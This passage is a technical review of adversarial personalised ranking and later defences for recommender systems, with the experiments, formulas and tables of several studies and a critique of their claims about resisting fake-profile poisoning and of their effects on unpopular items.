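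Public datasets don't show what an account or an interaction would cost an attacker. In the Amazon-book test, 526 fake accounts with up to 57 books each could produce about 30,000 interactions. If these were only clicks, the attack might be cheap. If the recommender learned only from purchases, the attacker would have to buy about 30,000 books, perhaps returning some, to get a target shown to fewer than 50 more readers. Paying real customers for reviews, discussed later with the evidence from working systems, avoids many of the checks on new accounts but also costs money.

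## Adversarial personalised ranking: the method and its first experiments

Adversarial personalised ranking (APR) trains a recommender to keep its rankings accurate when its learned parameters shift in the most damaging direction. *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 15 articles had by then built new recommenders around it. APR adds one term to the loss of Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), the pairwise training method that several of the fake-profile attacks targeted.

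### The BPR loss

Clicks and purchases show what people chose, but not what they rejected. Someone who hasn't bought a book may dislike it or may never have seen it. A common fix is to put a zero in every empty cell of the user-item table and train the model to reproduce the table. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009), in *BPR*, point out that the empty cells represent the items the recommender will later have to rank. A model flexible enough to fit the table perfectly would score all of these items at zero, so it could not rank them.

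BPR trains on pairs instead. Each training example is a triple (u, i, j), made up of a user u, an item i that u chose and an item j that u has not chosen. BPR assumes only that u prefers i to j. The loss is

L_BPR(θ) = Σ −ln σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j)) + μ‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over all triples and θ stands for all the user and item vectors together. In matrix factorisation, s(u, i) is again the dot product p·q of the user's and the item's vectors.

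The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the score difference into a number between 0 and 1, which Rendle and colleagues treat as the probability that u prefers i to j. A difference of zero gives 0.5. They assume that users and pairs are independent, so the probability of all the observed preferences is a product. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a sum of penalties. The last term comes from assuming that, before any data are observed, the numbers in the vectors are likely to be close to zero. It penalises long vectors, with a strength set by μ.

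The penalty for a pair depends only on the score difference d, as does the weight 1 − σ(d), which sets how strongly training corrects the pair.

| Score difference d | Loss, −ln σ(d) | Weight of the correction, 1 − σ(d) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 (tie) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

There are far too many triples to go through them all. One of the datasets He and colleagues used has 730,790 ratings and 25,815 businesses, which makes nearly 19 billion triples. BPR therefore draws triples at random, which Rendle and colleagues found converges much faster than working through the data one user at a time. For each triple it makes three small changes, with step size η:

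- The user's vector moves by η(1 − σ(d)) times (q_i − q_j), towards the chosen item and away from the other one.
- The chosen item's vector moves by η(1 − σ(d)) times p, towards the user.
- The other item's vector moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Rendle and colleagues show that the BPR loss closely resembles a smooth version of AUC, the share of these pairs that the model puts in the right order. As with Kendall's tau, a pair counts the same at the top of a list as at the bottom. The loss includes no pairs of two chosen items or two unchosen items, because the data don't show which of the two the user prefers. A recommendation list normally contains only items the user has not chosen yet, so BPR affects the order within that list only indirectly, through vectors learned from other comparisons. APR works on the same pairs as BPR.

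### How far a vector must move to reverse a pair

Suppose a user has the vector (1, 0), the item she chose has (0.8, 0.2), and an item she has not chosen has (0.5, 0.6). The scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so the model orders the pair correctly, with a difference of 0.3.

The difference between the two item vectors is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. If only the user's vector moves, the score difference falls fastest when the move is in the opposite direction to this vector. A move of length e in that opposite direction lowers the score difference to 0.3 − 0.5e, so the order flips once e exceeds 0.6.

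| Length of the shift, e | User's vector | Score of chosen item | Score of other item | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | (0.70, 0.40) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | (0.58, 0.56) | 0.576 | 0.626 | −0.05 |

A shift of the same length in another direction may do nothing or even help. For example, moving the user's vector by 0.7 in the direction of (0.3, −0.4) widens the difference to 0.65.

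APR also shifts the item vectors, each by up to the same length. This moves the chosen item away from the user and the other item towards her. With shifts of 0.1 on all three vectors, the score difference falls from 0.3 to 0.062. The order flips when the shifts reach about 0.13, compared with 0.6 when only the user vector moves.

### The worst-case disturbance

He and colleagues took the idea from image recognition, where researchers had found that a faint, calculated change to a photograph of a panda could make a trained network label it a gibbon. The same method can't be applied directly to a recommender like this one, because its only inputs are the identities of a user and an item. An identity can't be changed slightly, since replacing user 17 with user 18 makes the example about somebody else. So He and colleagues applied the small changes to the learned vectors instead.

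They define the worst-case disturbance as the one that raises the BPR loss most within a limit:

Δ_adv = the Δ that maximises L_BPR(θ + Δ), with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε applies separately to each user and item vector. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, because the shifts to users and items multiply one another inside the scores and the loss is not linear. He and colleagues therefore treat the loss as a straight slope near the current vectors:

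L_BPR(θ + Δ) ≈ L_BPR(θ) + Γ·Δ,

where Γ is the gradient of the loss. On a straight slope, the best move of a fixed length is directly uphill, so

Δ_adv = ε · Γ / ‖Γ‖.

This takes one gradient calculation. For a single triple, it gives the shifts in the example above. The user's vector moves in the opposite direction to q_i − q_j, the chosen item's vector moves in the opposite direction to p, and the other item's vector moves in the direction of p.

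Before proposing a defence, He and colleagues applied these shifts to a matrix factorisation model they had fully trained with BPR, and compared them with random shifts of the same size. On a dataset of Gowalla visits, random shifts of length 0.4 lowered nDCG over the top 100 by 1.6%, while calculated shifts of the same length lowered it by 21.2%.

At length 1, nDCG fell by 55.4%, although the share of training pairs in the right order fell by only 5.1%. The list is so long that a model can keep nearly all its pairs in order and still lose most of the ranking quality a user would notice. The dataset has 52,400 places, so a place that falls behind another 5% of them drops by about 2,600 positions, far out of the top 100.

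He and colleagues conclude that BPR had learned an overcomplicated function that fits the training data too closely. The results with random shifts support part of this reading, because the model can tolerate them. A separate test on ordinary data is needed to find out whether sensitivity to calculated shifts goes with poor recommendations.

### The APR objective and algorithm

APR trains the model to do well both with and without the disturbance:

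L_APR(θ) = L_BPR(θ) + λ · L_BPR(θ + Δ_adv).

The setting λ controls how much the disturbed loss adds to the total loss. In the example, the ordinary loss is 0.554, and shifts of 0.1 on all three vectors give a disturbed loss of 0.663. With λ at 1, the total is 1.217. Training can lower the total by widening the score difference or by arranging the vectors so that the same shifts reduce that difference less.

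He and colleagues also write the whole procedure as a min-max problem:

min over θ of max over Δ, with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, of L_BPR(θ) + λ · L_BPR(θ + Δ).

The inner step looks for the most harmful disturbance to the current model, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce the harm. Training alternates between them:

1. Train the model with BPR until it stops improving.
2. Draw a triple (u, i, j) at random.
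3. Compute the gradient of the disturbed loss and scale it to length ε for each of the three vectors.
4. Hold that disturbance fixed and take one ordinary training step to lower L_APR.
5. Repeat from step 2 until accuracy on a set of held-back interactions stops improving.

In practice, He and colleagues process 512 triples at a time. If a user or item occurs in several of them, they add up its gradients before scaling the result to length ε.

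They start from a BPR-trained model because a half-trained one has more basic errors to correct. They argue that disturbances become useful only once the model starts to overfit, or learn chance patterns in the training data that don't hold for new data. They suggest that adjusting ε during training might also work, but did not try it.

The extra term also keeps training going after BPR has nearly stopped. Once a pair has a score difference of 5, BPR's correction has a weight of 0.007 and hardly changes the vectors. If the disturbance cuts the difference to 1, the extra term corrects the pair with a weight of 0.27. Anelli and colleagues measured these weights during training on a small set of Amazon ratings. After a few passes through the data, BPR's weight was below 0.01 for more than 85% of the triples. Under APR, the weight computed with the disturbance was below 0.1 for fewer than 10%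 of the triples, even after 100 further passes. They also found side effects on which items the model recommends, which the next section covers.

### The 2018 experiments

He and colleagues tested APR on three public datasets. The Yelp data had 25,677 users and 25,815 businesses, the Pinterest data had 55,187 users and 9,916 images, and the Gowalla data had 54,156 users and 52,400 places. They represented each user and item as a vector of 64 numbers.

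For each user, they hid one interaction (the latest one, if the data had dates) and trained on the rest. They then ranked every item the user had not interacted with in the training data and checked the hidden item's position. The hit ratio is the share of users whose hidden item ranked in the top K.

They first trained matrix factorisation with BPR for 1,000 passes. They then trained one copy further with APR (ε = 0.5, λ = 1) and another with BPR, so extra training time could not explain the difference. Further BPR training brought little improvement. The table gives the final results on undisturbed data for the top 100.

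| Dataset | Hit ratio, BPR | Hit ratio, APR | nDCG, BPR | nDCG, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.172 | 0.189 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| Pinterest | 0.340 | 0.360 | 0.089 | 0.094 |
| Gowalla | 0.507 | 0.576 | 0.188 | 0.221 |

APR's gain averaged 11.2% across both measures and list lengths of 50 and 100, ranging from about 6% on Pinterest to 19% on Gowalla. On Yelp, the hidden business reached the top 100 for about 420 more of the 25,677 users. APR also did 2.9% better on average than NeuMF, a neural recommender with many more parameters. IRGAN, which uses a different kind of adversarial training, beat APR on one measure on Yelp and tied it on another, but did worse elsewhere.

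The gain was smaller for models with short vectors. He and colleagues take this as a sign that APR reduces overfitting, since a small model has less capacity to overfit. On all three datasets, APR with 32 numbers per vector had a higher hit ratio than BPR with 64. APR was very sensitive to ε, the size of the disturbance. With ε below 0.1, it behaved much like BPR, and above 1 its accuracy collapsed. It was much less sensitive to λ, giving similar results for values from 1 to nearly 1,000.

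He and colleagues then disturbed the finished models with one-step shifts of three lengths. The table gives the fall in nDCG.

| Length of shift, ε | Yelp, BPR | Yelp, APR | Pinterest, BPR | Pinterest, APR | Gowalla, BPR | Gowalla, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.1% | 4.7% | 9.5% | 2.6% | 26.3% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 42.7% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% | 53.0% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 31.0% | 55.7% | 23.4% | 78.0% | 29.2% |

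APR considerably reduced the damage at every length, including those above the 0.5 used in training. He and colleagues report the effect of random shifts only for BPR, so there is no comparable figure for APR.

Some of this resistance may come from longer vectors. In the earlier example, doubling all three vectors would raise the score difference from 0.3 to 1.2 and the distance between the items from 0.5 to 1. The user's vector would then have to move by 1.2 instead of 0.6 to flip the pair, although every list would stay the same. He and colleagues did find that APR makes vectors longer, while the usual penalty μ‖θ‖² makes them shorter. They argue that APR must do more than stretch the vectors, because stretching alone could not improve recommendations. That argument explains the gain on clean data but doesn't show how much of the resistance would remain if ε grew in proportion to the vectors.

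### How strong was the BPR baseline?

The 11.2% gain over BPR means less if BPR could have done better. In *Revisiting BPR*, Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) compared public versions of BPR and found that some scored up to 50% worse than they should. They also varied the parts of BPR one at a time. On the MovieLens-20M film ratings, replacing one shared penalty on vector length with separate penalties for users, chosen items and other items raised nDCG over the top 100 from 0.367 to 0.388, a gain of 6%. The same change made results worse on a large song dataset, so the best version depends on the data.

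He and colleagues tuned BPR's step size and penalty, and trained all the models with Adagrad, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Milogradskii and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did better than the adaptive optimisers they tried in their own version of BPR. A public version that uses Adagrad also did poorly, though it differed in other ways. Milogradskii and colleagues got their best results on MovieLens-20M by selecting unchosen items so that training concentrated on pairs that were hard for the model to rank.

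APR's disturbance has a similar effect because it makes easy pairs hard again, so APR might gain less over a BPR model that already trains on harder pairs. Milogradskii and colleagues did not test APR, so this is a guess. The 2018 comparison is good evidence that APR improved the BPR models it started from, but weaker evidence that it would improve the best available ones by as much.

### What robustness means here

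In these experiments, a model is robust if its recommendations lose little accuracy when its learned vectors shift a limited distance in a harmful direction. Attackers don't make such shifts directly, since anyone able to edit the vectors on a platform's servers could just as easily edit the finished lists.

He and colleagues' stated aim for APR is a model that generalises better, meaning it predicts new choices more accurately, rather than protection against manipulation. They call research on fake profiles "orthogonal" to their own. Fake profiles also move vectors, but they do so through training and usually promote one chosen item. The APR disturbance moves all the vectors in a batch at once and is designed to make the rankings worse overall. The next section covers later theory and tests on whether resistance to one brings resistance to the other.

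Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020), largely the same team as in the 2021 study, also say in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* that the scenario involves no intruder who changes a model's parameters. They suggest that similar shifts might arise when a platform updates its model for new users or products. But there is no reason why an ordinary update should move every vector in the most harmful direction. Random shifts had little effect in the 2018 tests, which suggests that the worst-case figures would greatly overstate the damage from routine updates.

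The same paper tests whether APR still resists harmful shifts when a better search finds them. The 2018 experiments used a single gradient step to find the shifts, in both training and testing. Anelli and colleagues instead took many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one. On listening data from Last.fm, they measured nDCG over the top ten, a shorter list than He and colleagues had used.

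| Disturbance, Last.fm | BPR | APR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 0.242 |
| One step | 0.122 | 0.215 |
| Many steps, average over different numbers of steps | 0.010 | 0.103 |

APR again did better than BPR on clean data, by 19% on Last.fm and 3% on MovieLens-1M. It also kept some of its accuracy where BPR fell to the level of random recommendations. But the multi-step disturbance more than halved APR's accuracy on Last.fm and halved it on MovieLens-1M.

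The comparison exaggerates the benefit of taking many steps, because the many-step test also allowed larger shifts. He and colleagues limited the length of each vector's shift, while Anelli and colleagues limited the change in each of its 64 numbers separately. If all 64 change by the full 0.5, the vector moves by 4, eight times as far as in the one-step test.

Anelli and colleagues also report that 25 steps with a limit of 0.1 did about as much damage as one step with a limit of 0.5, and conclude that the multi-step method needs only a fifth of the disturbance. But each step was a quarter of the limit, so 25 of them could add up to 0.625, and the two disturbances may have been about the same length. The experiment shows that APR's protection fails under larger shifts than those it trained on, but not how much damage a better search could do within the original limit.

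### Product images and descriptions

Disturbances to data that sellers supply are closer to what an attacker can control. In *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), three of whom had also worked on APR, adapted it to recommenders that use pictures. They called the method adversarial multimedia recommendation (AMR).

AMR starts from VBPR, a version of BPR that includes images. A separate network, already trained to recognise pictures, turns each product photograph into a list of numbers c, called its features. The recommender then computes

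s(u, i) = p·(q + E·c),

where E is a table of learned weights that converts the features into a vector of the same length as p and q. During training, AMR replaces c with c + Δ, where Δ is the one-step disturbance of length ε that raises the BPR loss most. The rest of the procedure follows APR, including the start from a fully trained model.

Tang and colleagues would have preferred to perturb the pixels, but that required retraining the image network along with the recommender. They expected this to be slow and to cause overfitting, because the network has a very large number of weights and most users have made few choices. AMR therefore leaves the image network and its weaknesses unchanged, and alters only how the recommender uses the network's output.

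They tested AMR on a small Pinterest sample and on women's products from Amazon, ranking each user's hidden item against 999 others. On clean data, AMR was more accurate than VBPR by an average of 7.7% on Pinterest and 5.1% on Amazon. Disturbances of length 0.1 reduced VBPR's nDCG over the top ten by 11.9% on Pinterest and 30.4% on Amazon, and AMR's by 6.2% and 5.3%.

The improvement on Pinterest came largely from images that had no interactions in the training data. The hit ratio for these rose by 74%, compared with 6.2% for the others. When an item is new, a recommender has only its image to use, so better use of images should help new items most. Manipulating an image would also help a seller most when the item is new.

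The tests of AMR, like those of APR, measured a general loss of accuracy, not whether a seller could promote one product. In *Band Together*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) tested promotion directly, on recommenders that use both images and text. They picked 100 unpopular products, each with only five interactions, and disturbed the image and text features of one product at a time to push it into as many users' top 50 as possible. The attacker had full access to the model and improved the disturbance over ten steps.

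Their defence uses the same min-max training on pairs. An attacker could promote any product, so the training disturbs both chosen and unchosen items. They also tried a version that pushes the image and text disturbances in matching directions, because they had found that the two tend to respond to different groups of users, which can weaken a combined attack. The inner step of this version maximises the BPR loss plus a term that rewards similar image and text gradients.

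The table gives their results for VBPR on three sets of Amazon products. The middle columns show the average share of users who had the target in their top 50. Recall is the share of users whose hidden item reached the top ten when there was no attack.

| Products | Before attack | After attack, ordinary training | After attack, adversarial training | After attack, matched version | Recall, ordinary / matched |
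|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 0.667% | 4.11% | 2.45% | 1.54% | 0.050 / 0.048 |
| Sports | 0.025% | 7.25% | 0.029% | 0.026% | 0.059 / 0.051 |
| Clothing | 0.036% | 1.42% | 0.31% | 0.038% | 0.038 / 0.033 |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the attack's effect on sports products, but on baby products the target still reached more than twice as many users as before the attack. It is not entirely clear why the matched version worked better. Matching the two disturbances made attacks on the undefended model only slightly stronger, raising the share on clothing from 1.42% to 1.44%, but training on matched disturbances cut the share from 0.31% to 0.038%.

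The defence also made ordinary recommendations worse. The matched version lowered recall by 5% on baby products and 13% on the other two datasets, whereas APR and AMR had both improved accuracy. When Xian and colleagues varied the training settings, more accurate models were generally easier to attack. They chose their settings to resist promotion, while He and colleagues chose theirs for accuracy on held-back data, which may partly explain the difference.

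These promotion attacks still change features rather than the products' photographs and descriptions. A seller would have to find a real picture and readable text that produce the required feature values, and some combinations may not be achievable. Neither study tested that step, apart from one illustration by Tang and colleagues in which faint changes to the pixels pushed a user's preferred image below others.

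## Later theory and tests of adversarial personalised ranking

He and colleagues designed APR to improve accuracy, but later researchers have also recommended it as protection against fake profiles. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes APR and its relatives as widely recognised defences against poisoning. APR's value as a defence needs separate evidence, because it trains on perturbed vectors, whereas a poisoning attacker adds fake accounts.

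### From disturbed vectors to fake accounts

Fake profiles change a recommender's lists by changing the vectors it learns, so a recommender that keeps its rankings when vectors shift should resist the shifts that fake profiles cause. APR's disturbances also resemble a promotion attack, in which fake profiles move an item towards users who haven't chosen it. In each training triple, APR moves the unchosen item towards the user and trains the model to keep the chosen item above it.

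APR needs no examples of fake accounts, while many filters do. Zhang and colleagues trained a filter called GraphRfi on random fake profiles and tested it on news-reading data. It did not help against bandwagon profiles. The average target item reached the top 50 for 0.19% of users with the filter and 0.17% without it.

However, APR's limit ε is a distance, so a platform can't tell from it how many fake accounts its training has prepared it for. In the earlier bookshop example, which used a step size of 0.5, one fake account moved the target's vector by 0.35. If more accounts follow with the same vector, (0.75, 0), the second takes the total shift past 0.5, the limit that He and colleagues used in training. With a step size of 0.05, it takes 19 accounts to pass that limit. The number also depends on honest purchases and how many passes the training makes through the data.

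APR also protects the wrong comparison for this purpose because, like BPR, it never compares unchosen items with each other, and those are the items that compete for places in the list. Suppose a book that a reader bought scores 3.0, the ten highest-scoring books she hasn't bought score between 1.5 and 2.0, and the target scores 0.5. An attack that raises the target's score to 1.8 puts it in her top ten, even though the book she bought still scores 1.2 higher.

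### A theory with one item

To explain why adversarial training helps, Zhang and colleagues analysed a much simpler recommender. It has a single item, which each user either likes (r = 1) or dislikes (r = −1). The users' starting vectors are scattered at random around r·ū, where ū is a fixed average vector. The item's vector v starts as the average of r·u over all users. The recommender predicts a like if u·v is positive and a dislike otherwise, and training minimises

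L = −Σ r(u·v).

Adversarial training adds to the original loss λ times the same loss computed with perturbed vectors. A user's error is the probability, over the item's random starting vector, that the prediction is wrong.

The first theorem compares two ways of continuing after some ordinary training. One more adversarial pass gives a lower error than one more ordinary pass if

ε < min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖) / (ηλ)

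and ‖ū‖ is much larger than the scatter of users around it. Here ‖u‖ is the length of the user's current vector and η is the step size. The first condition caps the disturbance, and the second means that people who like the item and people who dislike it form clearly separate groups.

A single update shows why this works. For a user who likes the item, the most harmful shift moves the item's vector directly away from the user's. An ordinary step changes the user's vector to u + η·r·v, while the adversarial step changes it to

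(1 − ηλε/‖u‖)·u + η(1 + λ)·r·v.

The adversarial step shrinks the old vector and goes further in the right direction. The cap on ε keeps the first factor positive.

Suppose an item's vector is (1, 0) and a user who likes it has the vector (−0.1, 1), so the score is −0.1 and the prediction is wrong. Let η = 0.06, λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, and hold the item's vector fixed. The ordinary step raises the score to −0.04, which is still wrong, and the adversarial step raises it to 0.023. But if ε were zero, the adversarial loss would be twice the ordinary loss, and the step would still raise the score to 0.020. The theorem therefore partly compares a long training step with a short one. Step length can't fully explain APR's advantage in real recommenders, since He and colleagues found that further BPR training brought little improvement where APR brought a lot.

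The second theorem adds fake users, whose vectors may have any entries up to a fixed size. Under the same conditions, an adversarial pass again gives honest users a lower error than an ordinary pass. The theorem doesn't limit how high the error can go, so it would still hold if an attack raised the error from 5% to 40% under ordinary training and to 39% under adversarial training. The attacker in this model also chooses the fake users' vectors directly, so the result doesn't connect ε to a number of real purchases or clicks.

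The bigger problem is that the theory models a recommender with only one item, which predicts like or dislike and produces no ranked list. The theory therefore does not address how one item overtakes another. It also measures error on ratings already used in training, whereas a promotion attack is aimed at people who have never interacted with the promoted item.

Zhang and colleagues argue that any attack inevitably increases recommendation error, but their own experiments don't support this. On Yelp data, the undefended recommender's top 20 included 3.76% of users' hidden choices without an attack and 3.87% under one of the attacks. An attack can plant one item in a long list without making the rest of the list worse.

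### How much to disturb each user

Two more theorems give upper and lower bounds on how much each adversarial pass reduces the error, with and without fake users. Both bounds rise with ε up to the cap, so it pays to disturb each user as much as the cap allows, and the cap tends to be higher for users with longer vectors. Zhang and colleagues built their method, PamaCF, on this idea. It replaces APR's single limit with ρ·c(u), where

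c(u) = σ((‖u‖ − m) / m),

m is the average length of the users' vectors, and σ is the same function as in the BPR loss. If m is 2 and ρ is 0.9, users with vectors of length 1, 2 and 4 get limits of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.66. The same limit applies to the two items in each of the user's triples.

The rule follows only loosely from the theory. With a step size of 0.01, λ at 1 and vectors of length 1, the theoretical cap is 100, but He and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed with ε above 1. PamaCF keeps the idea that longer vectors tolerate larger shifts, and the developer sets ρ by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues' plots for five Gowalla users give some direct evidence that limits differ between users. Recommendations improved as the disturbance grew and then became much worse, but the turning point varied from user to user.

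*Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, used a different guide. The team trained recommenders on poisoned Gowalla data for 300 passes and checked every 30 passes whether each user's top 50 contained a target item. Most users never had one, and hardly any had one at all ten checks. Most of the affected users switched several times between having a target in their top 50 and having none.

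Users with a low training loss were more likely to be affected, probably because a recommender that fits a user's history closely also picks up the false associations planted around it. A single perturbation limit (ε) does not suit both groups. In one pair of cases, APR with ε at 0.2 failed to protect a vulnerable user, while 0.7 protected that user but made recommendations worse for someone the attack had not affected.

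Their method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), is meant to disturb well-fitted users more than others. It multiplies ρ by

g(u) = σ(L̄ / (L_u − L̄)),

where L_u is the user's loss and L̄ is the average. As printed, this formula does the opposite. A user with half the average loss gets a factor of 0.12, and one with 1.5 times the average gets 0.88. The paper's explanation and examples all describe larger disturbances for users with low losses, so the formula probably contains a sign error, and anyone who wants to use VAT should check the released code. If the code follows the explanation, VAT and PamaCF may favour many of the same users, because longer vectors tend to produce larger score differences and so lower losses.

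### Flat regions and a cheaper method

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, explain APR's accuracy differently. They first removed the ordinary BPR loss from APR and found that training on the disturbed loss alone worked about as well. They then split the disturbed loss into two parts:

max L(θ + Δ) = L(θ) + [max L(θ + Δ) − L(θ)].

The part in brackets measures sharpness, or how far the loss can rise within a distance ε of the current vectors. APR therefore leads training towards flat regions, where the loss stays low for nearby vectors too. SharpAP, the fake-profile attack described earlier, uses the same principle to choose profiles that still work when the surrogate's weights shift.

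Chen and colleagues also cite a general bound, under which the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within the distance ε, plus a term that grows with the length of the vectors relative to ε. This bound helps explain why APR predicts new choices better. It doesn't extend to poisoning, because it assumes that the training data are a random sample from the same source as the new data, and fake profiles are not.

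APR is slow because it computes the gradient twice for each batch. Chen and colleagues' alternative, SharpCF, drops the disturbance and discourages rapid change instead. After 200 passes of BPR training, it adds the penalty

(λ/B) · Σ (s_now(u, i) − s_before(u, i))²,

where the sum runs over the B chosen items in a batch and s_before is the score from three passes earlier. On Amazon book data, one pass took 128 seconds with BPR, 230 with APR and 129 with SharpCF. Across four datasets, SharpCF was on average 18.1% more accurate than BPR and 6.8% more accurate than APR. Chen and colleagues did not test it with fake users.

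### Tests with fake accounts

The studies of PamaCF and VAT used the same data and attacks and report the same figures for older methods, so their results are directly comparable. The datasets were Gowalla, Yelp and MIND (news-reading records). Fake accounts, equal in number to 1% of users, promoted five items that had not been in any user's top 50. Of the four attacks, one used random profiles, one used bandwagon profiles, and two, DP and Rev (the RevAdv attack described earlier), used optimised profiles. None of the attackers had access to the recommender.

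The table gives the average share of users who got a target in their top 50 when the recommender was matrix factorisation.

| Data and attack | No defence | APR | SharpCF | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.204% | 0.121% | 0.070% |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.169% | 0.101% | 0.064% |
| Gowalla, DP | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.303% | 0.028% | 0.021% |
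| Gowalla, Rev | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.350% | 0.103% | 0.079% |
| Yelp, random | 0.035% | 0.012% | 0.034% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| Yelp, bandwagon | 0.073% | 0.057% | 0.072% | 0.040% | 0.028% |
| Yelp, DP | 0.223% | 0.185% | 0.226% | 0.142% | 0.135% |
| Yelp, Rev | 0.153% | 0.098% | 0.152% | 0.090% | 0.045% |
| MIND, random | 0.032% | 0.083% | – | 0.026% | 0.012% |
| MIND, bandwagon | 0.169% | 0.068% | – | 0.032% | 0.016% |
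| MIND, DP | 0.023% | 0.008% | – | 0.002% | 0.000% |

PamaCF had the lowest attack success in every row, tying with VAT in one. Zhang and colleagues give its average reduction in attack success over the best earlier method as 44.92% in their introduction and 49.92% in their results. The 11 reductions they list for matrix factorisation average 48.9%. For the random and bandwagon attacks on Gowalla, the best earlier result came from using no defence. VAT's reported reduction compared with the same earlier methods was 21.53%.

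The Rev attack put the average target item in the top 50 recommendations for only about 73 of Gowalla's 29,858 users, and PamaCF cut this to about 24.

APR gave no consistent protection. On Gowalla, target items reached more users with APR than without it under three of the four attacks, though the results varied too much between runs to establish that APR made the attacks worse. APR did make recommendations considerably more accurate on the same data, raising nDCG over the top 20 from 0.072 to 0.105 under the random attack. SharpCF found more of users' held-out choices than either APR or the undefended model, yet it increased the success of the DP attack by half, well beyond the variation between runs. Lower recommendation error, which the theorems address, evidently does not guarantee that a target item will reach fewer people.

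APR's effect also depends on the type of recommender. With LightGCN, APR reduced the success rates of all four attacks on Gowalla and nearly halved the rate for bandwagon profiles. With a neural recommender, it again nearly halved the rate for bandwagon profiles but doubled the rate for Rev, from 0.210% to 0.426%. PamaCF had the lowest attack success rate in all eight tests.

PamaCF also improved recall over the top 20 by an average of 13.84% across clean and poisoned data, compared with the undefended matrix factorisation model. On clean data alone, the gains were 19% on Gowalla, 11% on Yelp and 8% on MIND. APR by itself achieved most of the gain on Gowalla and Yelp, with improvements of 15% and 9%.

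The undefended model may have been weak, too. It had a recall of 11.4% on Gowalla and 3.8% on Yelp, which PamaCF raised to 13.5% and 4.2%. Chen and colleagues report 16.7% and 5.9% for ordinary BPR on versions of both datasets with the same numbers of users, items and interactions. The two teams may have divided the data or set up their models differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a weak baseline can exaggerate a gain, so PamaCF might improve a well-tuned model by less than 13.84%. Milogradskii and colleagues' results cast doubt on the size of APR's original gain for the same reason.

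### Attackers who know the defence

With one exception, the attackers in these tests did not design their profiles around the defence. The exception, in the study of VAT, was a version of DP adapted to the defence and tested on Gowalla. Its success against VAT was 0.033%, compared with 0.028% for the ordinary version. Against the best earlier defence, it was 0.049%, compared with 0.034%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that VAT does better against adaptive attacks, but only its lead over the other defence grew. The adapted attack did slightly better than the ordinary one against both defences, by amounts within the variation between runs. They did not adapt Rev, the strongest attack on the undefended Gowalla model, because they considered it too closely tied to the recommender's loss function.

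Xie and colleagues found in 2026 that PamaCF only partly stopped SharpAP. Neither they nor PamaCF's developers report a test in which the attacker knew that PamaCF was in use. Such an attacker could train the surrogate with PamaCF, or concentrate on users with short vectors, whom PamaCF disturbs least. Either approach might recover some of the attack's lost effect.

Multi-step disturbances more than halved APR's accuracy on Last.fm, which is another reason for caution. Retraining on fake profiles also moves vectors through many small steps, and the total movement can exceed APR's limit.

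Anelli and colleagues also tested how the density of the data changes the effect of these disturbances. They made ten smaller versions of MovieLens by removing users and films with few ratings. A multi-step disturbance reduced BPR's nDCG by 44% when the table of users and films was 5% full, and by 29% when it was 14% full. APR's losses depended much less on density. Gowalla's table is less than 0.1% full, so an undefended model may be more fragile on such sparse data than it is on MovieLens. However, these disturbances reduce overall accuracy, and sparse data might affect a promotion attack differently.

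### The effect on unpopular items

APR's gain in accuracy can come at the expense of less popular items. Anelli and colleagues traced this to how BPR and APR pair items a user chose with items the user did not. Chosen items appear in training as often as people choose them, while the methods draw unchosen items evenly from the catalogue. In their Amazon data, the most popular 20% of products accounted for 57% of the interactions, so a product in this group appeared as the chosen item nearly three times as often as it appeared as the unchosen one. The remaining products appeared as the chosen item only about half as often as the unchosen one. Training therefore pushes popular products up the ranking more often than down, and pushes the rest down more often than up.

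Under BPR, these pushes soon fade, but APR keeps making large corrections, so the imbalance grows. Anelli and colleagues measured the results in top-50 lists:

| Measure | Amazon, BPR | Amazon, APR | MovieLens-100K, BPR | MovieLens-100K, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Share of catalogue recommended to anyone | 99.4% | 90.6% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Average popularity of recommended items | 107 | 131 | 177 | 177 |
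| Share of each list outside the most popular 20% | 35% | 28% | 29% | 28% |
| Novelty | 6.04 | 5.68 | 2.77 | 2.76 |

On Amazon, APR raised nDCG by about 5%, while the share of less popular products fell by a fifth. On MovieLens-100K, it improved accuracy with almost no such effect. Anelli and colleagues suggest that the sparser Amazon data might explain the difference, but two datasets are too few to establish this.

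Their multi-step study shows a larger loss of variety in shorter lists. Without disturbance, BPR's top-ten lists on Last.fm contained 6,220 different items across all users, while APR's contained 3,847. On MovieLens-1M, the counts were 2,247 for BPR and 1,486 for APR.

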